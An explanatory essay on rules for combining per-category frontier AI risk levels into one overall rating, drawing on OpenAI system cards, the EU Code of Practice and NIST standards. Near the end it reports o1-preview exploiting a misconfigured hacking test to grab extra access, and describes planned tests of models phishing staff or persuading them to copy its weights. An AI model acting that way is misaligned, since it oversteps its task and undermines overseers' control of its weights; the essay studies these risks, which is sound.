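# Rules for combining per-category risk levels into an overall risk rating for a frontier AI model

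## What goes into an overall risk rating

An overall risk rating is a single grade, such as "Medium" or "High", for the danger that an AI model could pose. Companies that develop frontier models test each model in several areas of risk, such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, give it a level in each area, and then combine those levels into one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. Its examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, which newer models have since overtaken.

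The rule for combining the levels matters because two reasonable rules can produce different overall ratings from the same test results, and developers tie decisions to that rating, including whether to release the model. Choosing a rule is harder because some harms require several abilities at once, and a model can have all of them at a middling level without rating high in any one category.

### Four categories and four levels

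The model case here is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the document in which the company set out how it would track catastrophic risks. By "catastrophic" OpenAI meant hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. It scored models in four categories:

- Cybersecurity covers the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems.
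- CBRN covers help with creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.
- Persuasion covers convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them.
- Model autonomy covers a model's ability to carry out chains of actions by itself. OpenAI considered it a prerequisite for a model to copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources.

OpenAI has since changed the scheme. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and the same revision dropped the Low and Medium levels. Another rewrite was under way in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The 2023 version is still better to learn from because it has a complete grid of four categories by four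 levels. Its categories are also still current, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offense, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI gave three reasons for scoring risk by category. First, developers can tune a general-purpose model for one purpose, and a version tuned for hacking may show hacking ability that the ordinary version doesn't, so each category needs its own worst-case test. Abilities also improve at different speeds, and OpenAI wanted its duties to start as soon as the risk in any one category rose. Second, specialists in each field can build the tests for that field. Third, a problem in one category allows a narrow fix, which disrupts less than restricting the whole model.

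OpenAI also conceded that the categories are "not necessarily independent and are likely to interact with each other". It had grouped the risks partly for operational efficiency and partly to keep the list short. Most of the difficulty in combining levels arises because an attacker may use capabilities from several categories together.

Each category has four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The cybersecurity definitions, shortened, run as follows. (An exploit is a method or piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.)

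| Level | What the model can do in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with non-programming work such as translation or data analysis, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack |
| Medium | Makes attackers considerably more productive (for example, more than twice as fast) at key tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack |
| High | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation once it has a detailed strategy |
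| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone |

Medium means something different in each of the other categories. In CBRN, the model gives existing experts meaningfully better help with making a known threat. In persuasion, its writing is about as convincing as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. In autonomy, it can either reliably chain varied actions and acquire resources, such as a rented cloud server, or finish well-specified coding tasks with off-the-shelf software. These abilities are not at all obviously equally dangerous. OpenAI itself called its estimates of the levels "speculative".

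### How test results become a level

OpenAI's main cybersecurity test was a set of "capture the flag" challenges, hacking exercises in which the model must find a secret string inside a deliberately vulnerable system. The scores below come from three of OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents that a developer publishes with its models: the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the system card for o1 (2024), and the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a model that searches the web and writes reports.

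| Model | High-school challenges solved | Collegiate | Professional | Cybersecurity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| Deep research, without web access | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, with web access | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |

The rows are only roughly comparable. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each challenge and the others had twelve, and the two older models faced slightly older sets of challenges. The last row also overstates the model's ability, because in many runs it had found hints or published solutions online. Once OpenAI removed those runs, web access made no significant difference.

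No formula converts these percentages into a risk level. OpenAI's testing team uses indicators, which map test results to possible levels. When a result meets or nearly meets an indicator threshold, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts from across the company, analyses the data further before deciding on the level. Some of the evidence is human judgement. For o1, outside specialists worked through 34 scenarios about designing new chemical or biological weapons, using a version of the model without its safeguards. OpenAI reported that the specialists rated 22 scenarios Medium and 12 Low.

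A level therefore doesn't show how close the call was. GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than human-written articles in aggregate, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, this put the text version marginally into Medium. The Safety Advisory Group called the persuasion score "borderline medium" and rated every other category Low. Because OpenAI used the highest category as the overall rating, that one marginal result made the whole model Medium. A level can also be too low. OpenAI warned in both later cards that its tests give a lower bound, since better prompting or further tuning could bring out abilities that the testers missed.

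### Scores with and without safeguards

Every category in the 2023 scheme has two scores. The pre-mitigation score describes the model without safeguards, including versions the developer has tuned for the relevant misuse. The post-mitigation score describes the model with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI planned to run the same tests with and without safeguards. In its hypothetical scorecard, persuasion and autonomy each fall from Medium to Low after mitigation.

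In practice, mitigations have lowered the second score less than the sample suggests. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the unprotected deep research model scored above 20% in every part of the test, while the released version refused and scored 0% on all the steps of physically producing the threat. Its post-mitigation level in CBRN was still Medium. For o1, the Safety Advisory Group gave the same levels before and after mitigation, "to err on the side of caution". That seems sensible because people do find ways around refusals, but it means a safeguard can greatly change a test result without changing the risk level.

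### Gates

A gate is a rule that forbids or requires an action once a level is reached. OpenAI set three main ones in 2023:

- It would release a model only if the post-mitigation score was Medium or below.
- It would continue to develop a model only if the post-mitigation score was High or below.
- It would harden its security if the pre-mitigation score reached High in any category, because someone who steals a model can get around its safeguards.

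Who has access to a model can matter as much as what the model refuses to do. OpenAI said in 2023 that restricting release to trusted parties might count as a mitigation, and its recent practice is similar. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first it had designated Critical in cybersecurity. In November, it gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

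Under the 2023 gates, moving from Medium to High stops a release, but moving from Low to Medium triggers none of the three gates. OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards after giving o1 and deep research Medium scores. Still, a model could go from Low to Medium in all four categories and pass every gate, unless the overall rating depends on how many categories have risen.

### What a level does not measure

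The four levels form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no defined distances between them. High is worse than Medium, and Medium is worse than Low, but the definitions do not make those two steps equal in size or two Mediums equivalent to one High.

The levels are also not amounts of risk, even though OpenAI called them "risk levels". Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. They point out that OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, which makes them capability thresholds. In the simplest case one multiplies the two parts of risk:

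expected harm = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 0.2 percentage points. The expected damage is then $200 million a year. If only vetted security firms can use the model, the increase might be 0.02 points and the expected damage $20 million. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of ten because it also depends on how many malicious people can get hold of the model, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared.

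Other industries set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI too unreliable to be used this way. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help decide where to set them. They warn that a company that doesn't use risk estimates may set its thresholds at different amounts of risk in different categories, such as autonomy and persuasion, without noticing. If so, a Medium in autonomy represents a different amount of risk from a Medium in persuasion, and any rule that compares or counts levels across categories would treat those two ratings as equal.

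### Four models to compare

A profile is the list of a model's risk levels, one for each category. Four levels in four categories allow 256 profiles, which a rule for the overall rating must sort into four grades. The invented profiles below are for comparing the rules. Their levels are post-mitigation, so the release gate applies to them directly.

| | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
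|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Model Q | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model R | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Model S | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

Among real models, deep research had the same profile as Model Q, and o1 had the same profile as Model S. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives a profile between those two, with Medium in every category except cybersecurity, which is Low. A real model probably wouldn't have Model P's profile, because High in cybersecurity already involves working through an attack without human help, which is hard to reconcile with Low autonomy. Model P is still useful as an example of a model with only one strong ability.

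The choice of rule can decide which of these models is released. If the developer takes the highest level in any category, P is High and Q is Medium, so the release gate blocks P and lets Q through. If the developer instead numbers the levels from 1 to 4 and adds them up, P scores 6 and Q scores 8, so a cut-off of 7 blocks Q and lets P through.

The levels alone let us compare the overall risk of only two pairs of models. Q is at least as high as R and S in every category, so it is hard to see how R or S could deserve a worse rating than Q. In the other four pairs, each model is higher than the other in at least one category, so the levels alone don't settle which is riskier overall.

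There is an argument for each candidate. P is the only one that could carry out a serious cyberattack from start to finish when given a detailed strategy. R is worse at hacking, but it can chain actions and acquire resources. OpenAI described autonomy as what lets people run misuse at scale that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down. S can help weapons experts and write convincingly. One of the persuasion tests that OpenAI sketched in 2023 was to see whether a biology lab would approve subtly dangerous research proposals written by a model, a task that draws on both of S's Medium categories. Q has all of these middling abilities, and no single score that would stop its release.

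## Deciding whether to give one overall rating at all

A developer could publish a model's risk level in each category without giving an overall rating. It could tie its requirements to the separate levels, so that High in cybersecurity brings one set of duties and High in CBRN another. OpenAI moved to this kind of arrangement in 2025. The European Union's code for AI developers, published the same year, also calls for a judgement of the model's overall risk.

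### What developers use the rating for

OpenAI's 2023 rules tied risk levels to decisions about release, further development and security, and OpenAI also published the ratings with its models. A single overall rating suits some of these uses better than others.

A single overall rating is best suited to decisions about security. Someone who steals a model gets all of its capabilities at once, so a company can't guard its hacking ability more closely than its persuasive ability. Decisions about release and further development are also yes or no, but the conditions for a yes can differ between categories. For example, a filter that catches questions about growing pathogens won't stop a request to break into a bank's network.

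A public report that gives only an overall grade leaves out a lot of information about the individual categories. Under the highest-category rule, GPT-4o, o1 and deep research are all rated Medium, although they had one, two and four categories at that level, respectively. Of the 256 possible profiles, the rule rates 15 as Medium and 65 as High, so a reader who sees only the grade can't tell which profile the model has.

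A developer can avoid this loss by publishing the per-category levels alongside the overall rating, as OpenAI's system cards did. It is harder to decide whether the overall rating then adds anything.

### Gates on single categories already take the maximum

Suppose a developer gives no overall rating and blocks release if any category is at High or above. A second developer gives an overall rating equal to the highest category and blocks release if that rating is High or above. The two developers block exactly the same models. If the highest level is at least High, then the category with that level is at least High. Conversely, if any category is at least High, the highest level can't be lower. With the levels numbered from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical), and x₁ to x₄ standing for the four categories:

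max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) ≥ 3 exactly when x₁ ≥ 3 or x₂ ≥ 3 or x₃ ≥ 3 or x₄ ≥ 3

The same holds at Medium and at Critical. A model's highest-category rating therefore follows from whether it has any category at Medium or above, at High or above, and at Critical. Model P has a category at High but none at Critical, so its rating is High. Models Q, R and S each have a category at Medium but none higher, so their rating is Medium. A developer that applies the same gate to every category is already combining the categories by the maximum, even if it doesn't publish an overall rating.

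A developer could also set its gates at different levels, for example at Medium in CBRN and High everywhere else. The rule is then no longer the plain maximum, but it still checks each category separately. Model Q has R's levels in cybersecurity and autonomy, and S's levels in CBRN and persuasion. If R and S both pass, Q must pass too, wherever the developer sets the gates. The developer therefore can't use such gates to approve R and S but stop Q for having all four abilities together.

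### What separate gates add

The advantage of separate gates is that they can call for different safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has three tracked categories. Besides dropping persuasion, OpenAI split up model autonomy, keeping AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, as a category of its own. The entries for the three categories require the following at High:

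| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external release | Required for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

(A misaligned model is one that causes harm on its own account, without a malicious user.)

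The security standard is the same in every row, and at Critical all three entries require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. These duties don't depend on which category triggered them, so the highest category level would be enough to determine them. The other two columns do depend on the category. For example, a model that is High only in self-improvement has the same highest level as one that is High only in biology, but the biology entry adds protection against misuse.

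For each planned release, OpenAI works out how the harm could plausibly happen, chooses safeguards for each route, and decides how well each safeguard has to work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the general form as an "if-then" relationship, in which a measure of the safeguards must reach a set value if a measure of risk reaches a corresponding one. An overall grade of High isn't enough by itself to choose the safeguards. If it triggered every safeguard for every category, the company would spend effort on protections the model doesn't need, while a smaller standard package might miss the actual danger.

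### What happened to the moderate levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps only the High and Critical levels. High means that a capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. Critical means that it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI removed Low and Medium because they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

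That is fair for the 2023 gates. Assigning a level also takes expert time, which is hard to justify if the level doesn't lead to any action. But in practice, Medium scores had prompted OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

Removing the lower two labels discards a lot of information. In the 2023 scheme, a model with no category at High could have any of 16 profiles, and without those labels they all look the same. Models Q, R and S become indistinguishable from a model that is Low in everything, even though Q has middling ability in every category.

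OpenAI's automated tests have preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it isn't High or Critical and recommend no further action. The group doesn't have to decide, even privately, whether the model is barely useful to an attacker or just short of High. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the OpenAI post announcing the change, also renamed the old scorecard the Capabilities Report, which is used to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

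Some of the information is still available in other forms. OpenAI promised to publish its capability evaluations for each tracked category with major releases, so outsiders may still see how many hacking challenges a model solved. It also said it would start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, so a model that comes close in one category should get attention. OpenAI made no comparable commitment for a model with middling scores in several categories, apart from a clause that links cyber capability with autonomy.

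OpenAI has since described a level below High again, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to meet legal requirements. The framework sorts models into three tiers for most categories, and the upper two closely follow High and Critical in cybersecurity and CBRN. Tier 1, the lowest, is very broad. In CBRN, it runs from minimal advantage over a search engine to minor help for experts. In cybersecurity, it runs from help no better than public resources to material technical assistance with live operations. Tier 1 therefore covers much of the range that used to be split between Low and Medium.

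### The rewrite announced in August 2026

According to Constantin, OpenAI decided to rewrite the Preparedness Framework because it dated mostly from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version by early December, so it is still unknown whether an overall rating will return. Its other publications since August contain judgements about whole models, but none is a grade built from category levels.

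In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. A safety case could cover combinations of capabilities, since its author can argue about the model as a whole, but only if someone thinks to include them.

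OpenAI's post of 18 November on managing frontier risk is closer to a working rule. At each stage, from research to public release, OpenAI evaluates whether "the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". During training, it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This decision covers the whole model, but it combines safeguards. Whether several moderate capabilities are dangerous together is a separate question, and a reviewer who starts from a list of single-category thresholds could judge whether the safeguards are sufficient without considering it.

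OpenAI's leaders have also suggested a measure that doesn't use categories. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations. A general measure like this might rise when many abilities improve together, even if none reaches High, but it wouldn't show which abilities had improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal is for common industry standards and doesn't settle what OpenAI's own framework will contain.

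### The EU's judgement on overall risk

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to CSET at Georgetown University. Its Safety and Security chapter came from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The chapter covers "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

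Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign the Code must define tiers or other criteria for each systemic risk. They must also describe and justify how they will use these to decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take steps such as restricting the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

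The Code requires a judgement of the overall risk, but not a grade. None of its ten commitments contains a formula for combining the separate risks into an overall one, and each company supplies its own.

Requiring a model to pass an overall test as well as a test for each category makes sense even when the risks don't interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company accepts up to a 0.3% yearly chance of catastrophe from any one category and up to 0.5% from the model as a whole. A model with a 0.2% chance in each of four categories passes every category test. If the four chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.8%, so the model fails the overall test. The chance would be higher if the model's capabilities made each other more dangerous.

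A company could still try to satisfy the Code by declaring the overall risk acceptable whenever each separate risk is acceptable. The Code's wording doesn't rule out this single-category approach, but the company would have to justify it. For Model Q, it would have to explain why the combined risk from four middling abilities in one system is acceptable.

OpenAI's public summary of its approach under the Code doesn't give such an explanation. In the part on accepting risk, OpenAI describes reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and adding safety margins, but doesn't describe a separate step for the overall risk. The full framework, which goes to the EU's AI Office, may contain more. Outsiders may not see it, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the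 risks.

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the EU's concept of systemic risk leaves key decisions about its content to private companies. The lack of a rule for combining risk levels seems to be a good example. Companies may also lack an overall risk limit to compare the combined rating with. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

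### Whether a single rating is worth having

The best reason to require an overall rating is that it makes someone responsible for the whole model. When specialists test only their own fields, a biologist may judge the CBRN results well without knowing that the same model can also write convincingly and rent a server. If the developer must sign off on an overall rating, someone has to consider those findings together. A rule fixed in advance also lets outsiders check the rating against it. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments made company decisions hard to predict, and a stated rule for the whole model would make those commitments less vague.

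The objection is that a rating can satisfy the requirement without anyone doing this work. If the overall rating is simply the highest category rating, anyone could read it off the profile, and it would block no model that passes the single-category gates. It would also treat a High in one category as equal to a High in another, even if the risks differ, and a single borderline result could decide it, as happened with GPT-4o.

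Whether to give an overall rating therefore depends on the rule used to calculate it. A developer can test a proposed rule by looking for two profiles that pass the same single-category gates but lead to different actions under the overall rating. Adding up the levels with a cut-off of 7 produces such a pair. R scores 6 and passes, while Q scores 8 and doesn't, although neither has a category at High. Taking the highest category level, with a gate at High, never produces such a pair, so a developer that prefers this rule could publish only the profile and make the same decisions.

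A developer that wants to respond to combinations of capabilities may not need an overall rating. It could keep the separate gates, add a written finding on whether the capabilities are acceptable together, and make release depend on both. That would fit the EU's wording and preserve the safeguards specific to each category. But the reviewers would need to know which capabilities are moderate, so the developer should keep recording Medium even if no single-category gate uses it.

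## Taking the highest category as the overall rating

Under the highest-category rule, Model P is High, and Models Q, R and S are Medium. OpenAI rated its models this way under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which it replaced in April 2025. The system cards it published before then show the rule applied to real models.

### OpenAI's rule and its reasoning

The 2023 framework does not explicitly define an overall rating. OpenAI wrote that its commitments would take effect when any one category became more severe. Under the framework, one category over the limit is also enough to stop a release or further development. OpenAI gave an explicit definition in August 2024, writing in the *GPT-4o System Card* that a model's overall risk is "determined by the highest risk across all categories".

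OpenAI argued that because abilities improve at different speeds, acting on the first category to rise errs on the side of safety. This is a good argument against waiting for every category to rise, which would in effect rate a model by its lowest category. Model P, which can carry out a serious cyberattack, would then be rated Low. Using the highest level is certainly safer than using the lowest, but OpenAI compared only these two options, and the highest level may still not be cautious enough for a model like Q, in which every category has risen part of the way.

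OpenAI had admitted that its categories were likely to interact. It partly addressed this by describing its initial categories as an attempt to find the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. If every such scenario requires at least one category to reach High, a gate at High in each category covers them all, including those that draw on several capabilities. The gates fail if a model could cause a catastrophe without exceeding Medium in any category, and the framework gives no argument about whether one could. OpenAI's rationale for each threshold mostly discusses that category by itself.

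The framework's two worked examples also each consider a single category. In one, a newly trained model reaches High in persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release until safeguards bring the level down to Medium, and tightens security against likely thieves, such as foreign disinformation groups. In the other, OpenAI's staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has mitigations that will keep the level at High. Neither example gives the levels of the other three categories, which would affect the outcome under this rule only if one of them were higher.

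OpenAI's sample scorecard had a fifth row for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of risk the company hadn't yet identified. A reviewer could conceivably have used this row to record a dangerous combination. However, the scorecards OpenAI later published for o3-mini and deep research have only the four named categories.

### Five models with the same rating

OpenAI published the following levels under the 2023 framework. The last row comes from the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes the company's largest model up to then.

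| Model | Card published | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy | Categories at Medium | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium | Low | 1 | Medium |
| o1 | December 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | 2 | Medium |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 3 | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 4 | Medium |
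| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | 2 | Medium |

For GPT-4o, the CBRN column shows a score that OpenAI gave for biological threats only. The o1 row matches the levels that The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reported in September 2024 for the preview versions of o1. It also fits OpenAI's descriptions of two later models, o3-mini as the first to reach Medium in autonomy (OpenAI, 2025) and deep research as the first to reach Medium in cybersecurity.

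The number of categories rated Medium rose from one for GPT-4o to four for deep research in less than seven months, but the overall rating stayed the same. GPT-4.5, released two days after the deep research card, had only two Mediums. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.5 wasn't a frontier model and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the risk tests. In the hacking exercises, for example, it solved 16% of the collegiate challenges and 2% of the professional ones, far fewer than deep research. The number of Mediums therefore depended on the kind of model as well as the release date.

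Deep research was also much closer to High than GPT-4o had been. OpenAI reported that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have earned a High rating. It expected models to reach that level soon.

The overall rating doesn't show how close deep research was to High in biology, because the scale has only four levels. It also doesn't show that deep research had reached Medium in the other three categories as well, because the rule keeps only the highest level. A finer scale would fix only the first problem.

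When OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for deep research, one reason it gave was the Medium levels "across all four risk areas". Only the four separate levels showed this breadth, since the overall rating was the same as GPT-4o's.

The series ends with GPT-4.5. The next card, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, was the first under the second version of the framework. It reports only that neither model reached High in any of the three categories OpenAI still tracked, which doesn't show how many categories would have been rated Medium.

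### What the rule gets right

The highest-category rule uses only the order of the levels, so nobody has to decide how far apart they are. Suppose one reviewer numbers the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another thinks High is far worse than Medium and numbers them 1, 2, 10 and 50. Under the rule, both will rate P as High and Q as Medium. If they add up the numbers instead, the first reviewer will find Q riskier (8 against 6) and the second will find P riskier (13 against 8).

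The rule also prevents compensation, where a low score in one category offsets a high score in another. Model P stays High no matter how low it scores in the other three categories. This seems right, because a model's ignorance of chemistry doesn't reduce the harm it could do in a cyberattack. The rule also gives the developer a reason to work on the most serious risk, since P can't drop to Medium until the developer addresses its hacking ability.

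Outsiders can check the result easily. In 2023, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. An auditor who accepts the levels assigned to the four categories can read off the overall rating, because the rule has no weights or cut-off values to dispute. Any disagreement must be about the evidence in a particular category, where a specialist can settle it.

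The rule also lets a company act on a high rating before every team has finished. If the cybersecurity team rates a model High, the overall rating will be at least High whatever the other teams find. Clearing a model takes longer because every category has to pass, and each additional category adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What the rule misses

Category levels below the highest have no effect on the overall rating. Q could lose its abilities in any three categories and still be rated Medium.

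The same thing happens inside the categories, because OpenAI defined many of the levels so that either of two abilities is enough. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can either develop high-value exploits or carry out a whole operation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, pointed out in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) that a model with both abilities would be almost at Critical, since it could find its own way into a system and then carry out the attack. Yet it gets the same High as a model with only one of the two. OpenAI scored persuasion similarly. GPT-4o's voice version was Low and its text version was Medium, so OpenAI rated the category Medium.

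The deep research card shows why judging each category alone can be a problem. OpenAI argued that its hacking exercises aren't representative of real operations. In an exercise, the model has one well-defined task, a hint about how to approach it, and the knowledge that a flaw exists. A real attacker has to chain together a long sequence of flaws, avoid the defences and work out which weaknesses matter. Partly for these reasons, OpenAI concluded that releasing the model didn't pose a significant risk to the general public.

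However, deep research was rated Medium in autonomy, which can mean that a model reliably chains varied actions. The rating doesn't prove that deep research could have run a real operation, because a model can also reach Medium through coding tasks. OpenAI attributed o3-mini's Medium rating to better coding and research engineering. The autonomy result could still weaken the reassurance about cybersecurity, and someone should have to check whether it does. The highest-category rule doesn't require this check, because two Medium ratings give an overall Medium either way. OpenAI did plan to build a realistic simulated network and test whether models could complete whole operations in it, which would measure cybersecurity and autonomy together.

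Some behaviour is also hard to assign to one category. The Decoder described a hacking exercise in which o1-preview found a mistake in the test system's setup that let it see all the running programs, including the one that held the secret string. The model started a modified copy of that program that displayed the string, instead of breaking into the original. OpenAI considered this harmless, but also described it as showing "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning roughly that the model gathered extra access because access was useful for its task. One incident in a badly configured test isn't much evidence of danger, but it shows a model combining technical skill and initiative while rated Low in both cybersecurity and autonomy.

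The tests that OpenAI sketched in 2023 have a similar gap. In one persuasion test, a model would try to trick employees into entering their passwords on a fake site. In another, it would try to talk them into copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new location. In one of the autonomy tests, it would try to break through the security around its own weights. A model might fail the autonomy test when it starts from outside but succeed with a password it got from an employee. None of the sketched tests covers getting a password and then using it to reach the weights.

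### The "high water mark" in US government security

US government agencies also use the highest category when they rate the security needs of their computer systems. Under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, issued in 2004 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency rates the potential impact of three kinds of security failure as low, moderate or high. Someone might read information they shouldn't (a loss of confidentiality), change or destroy it (a loss of integrity), or prevent people from using it (a loss of availability). Under FIPS 200, from 2006, the highest of the three ratings becomes the rating for the whole system. This "high water mark" determines the standard set of security controls that the agency starts from.

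One example in FIPS 199 is a system that controls electric power for a military installation. Its sensor data needs no confidentiality, but false or missing data could be disastrous, so the data is rated high for integrity and availability. The system also holds routine administrative information, which is rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The highest values are therefore low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because they think that disclosing how the system works could do more damage than the ratings of its data suggest. Under FIPS 200, the whole system is rated high.

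Taking the highest value is easier to justify in NIST's scheme than in OpenAI's, because NIST defines the levels the same way for all three ratings. Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one, whichever kind of failure causes it. OpenAI defines Medium by a different ability in each of its four categories, and those abilities are unrelated. NIST also justifies the high water mark on the grounds that a breach of one kind usually leads to the others. For example, an intruder who can alter the list of authorised users can then read the files. If breaches spread in this way, it makes sense to protect the whole system to the standard its highest-rated area requires. This argument doesn't cover cases where several moderate weaknesses together cause a harm worse than any of them would alone.

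The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for military and intelligence systems, decided against the high water mark. Under its Instruction 1253, agencies keep the three ratings separate when they choose controls. This gives 27 possible profiles, compared with three overall ratings under FIPS 200. The committee chose this approach because separate ratings let agencies match the controls more closely to the system, leaving less to adjust afterwards. The power system would get the controls for high integrity, high availability and moderate confidentiality.

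The committee objected to unnecessary protection, and its solution is similar to using separate gates for an AI model. That solution wouldn't change the controls for a profile like Q's, because a system that is moderate on all three counts gets moderate controls under either approach.

NIST's guide to assigning the ratings, Special Publication 800-60, is more relevant to combinations. NIST warns there that pieces of information with little sensitivity in isolation can be highly sensitive in aggregate, and it lets agencies adjust a rating for this. OpenAI made the same observation about privacy in the deep research card, noting that facts about a person that reveal little individually may reveal a lot once a model has collected them. An agency that follows NIST's guide makes the adjustment before it takes the highest value, so the high water mark accounts for the combination only because someone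 has already considered it.

### Whether lower thresholds would solve the problem

Mowshowitz called the highest-category rule "very good to see". He mainly objected to the thresholds. He thought the one for Critical was too high in several categories, and the one for High was clearly too high for autonomy and possibly for cybersecurity. He didn't directly discuss interactions between the categories, but some of his objections are relevant to them.

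Mowshowitz asked readers to imagine a model that lets many people carry out serious cyberattacks they couldn't manage before, as long as they keep helping it. Because High requires the model to work without human intervention, this model could be rated only Medium, and OpenAI's gates would allow its release. He thought it wasn't obvious that releasing it would be responsible. The example combines the model's cyber ability with autonomy supplied by the user. If a person can supply it, a moderately autonomous model might too.

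He also suggested adding one or two categories for some mix of raw capability, intelligence and economic value, partly because he was concerned that people would feel pressure to hand decisions over to a generally capable AI. With a category like this, the highest-category rule could take breadth into account. If Q's four middling abilities made it High in general capability, it would also be High overall. But someone would then have to decide how much general capability counts as High, which is much the same problem as combining the original categories.

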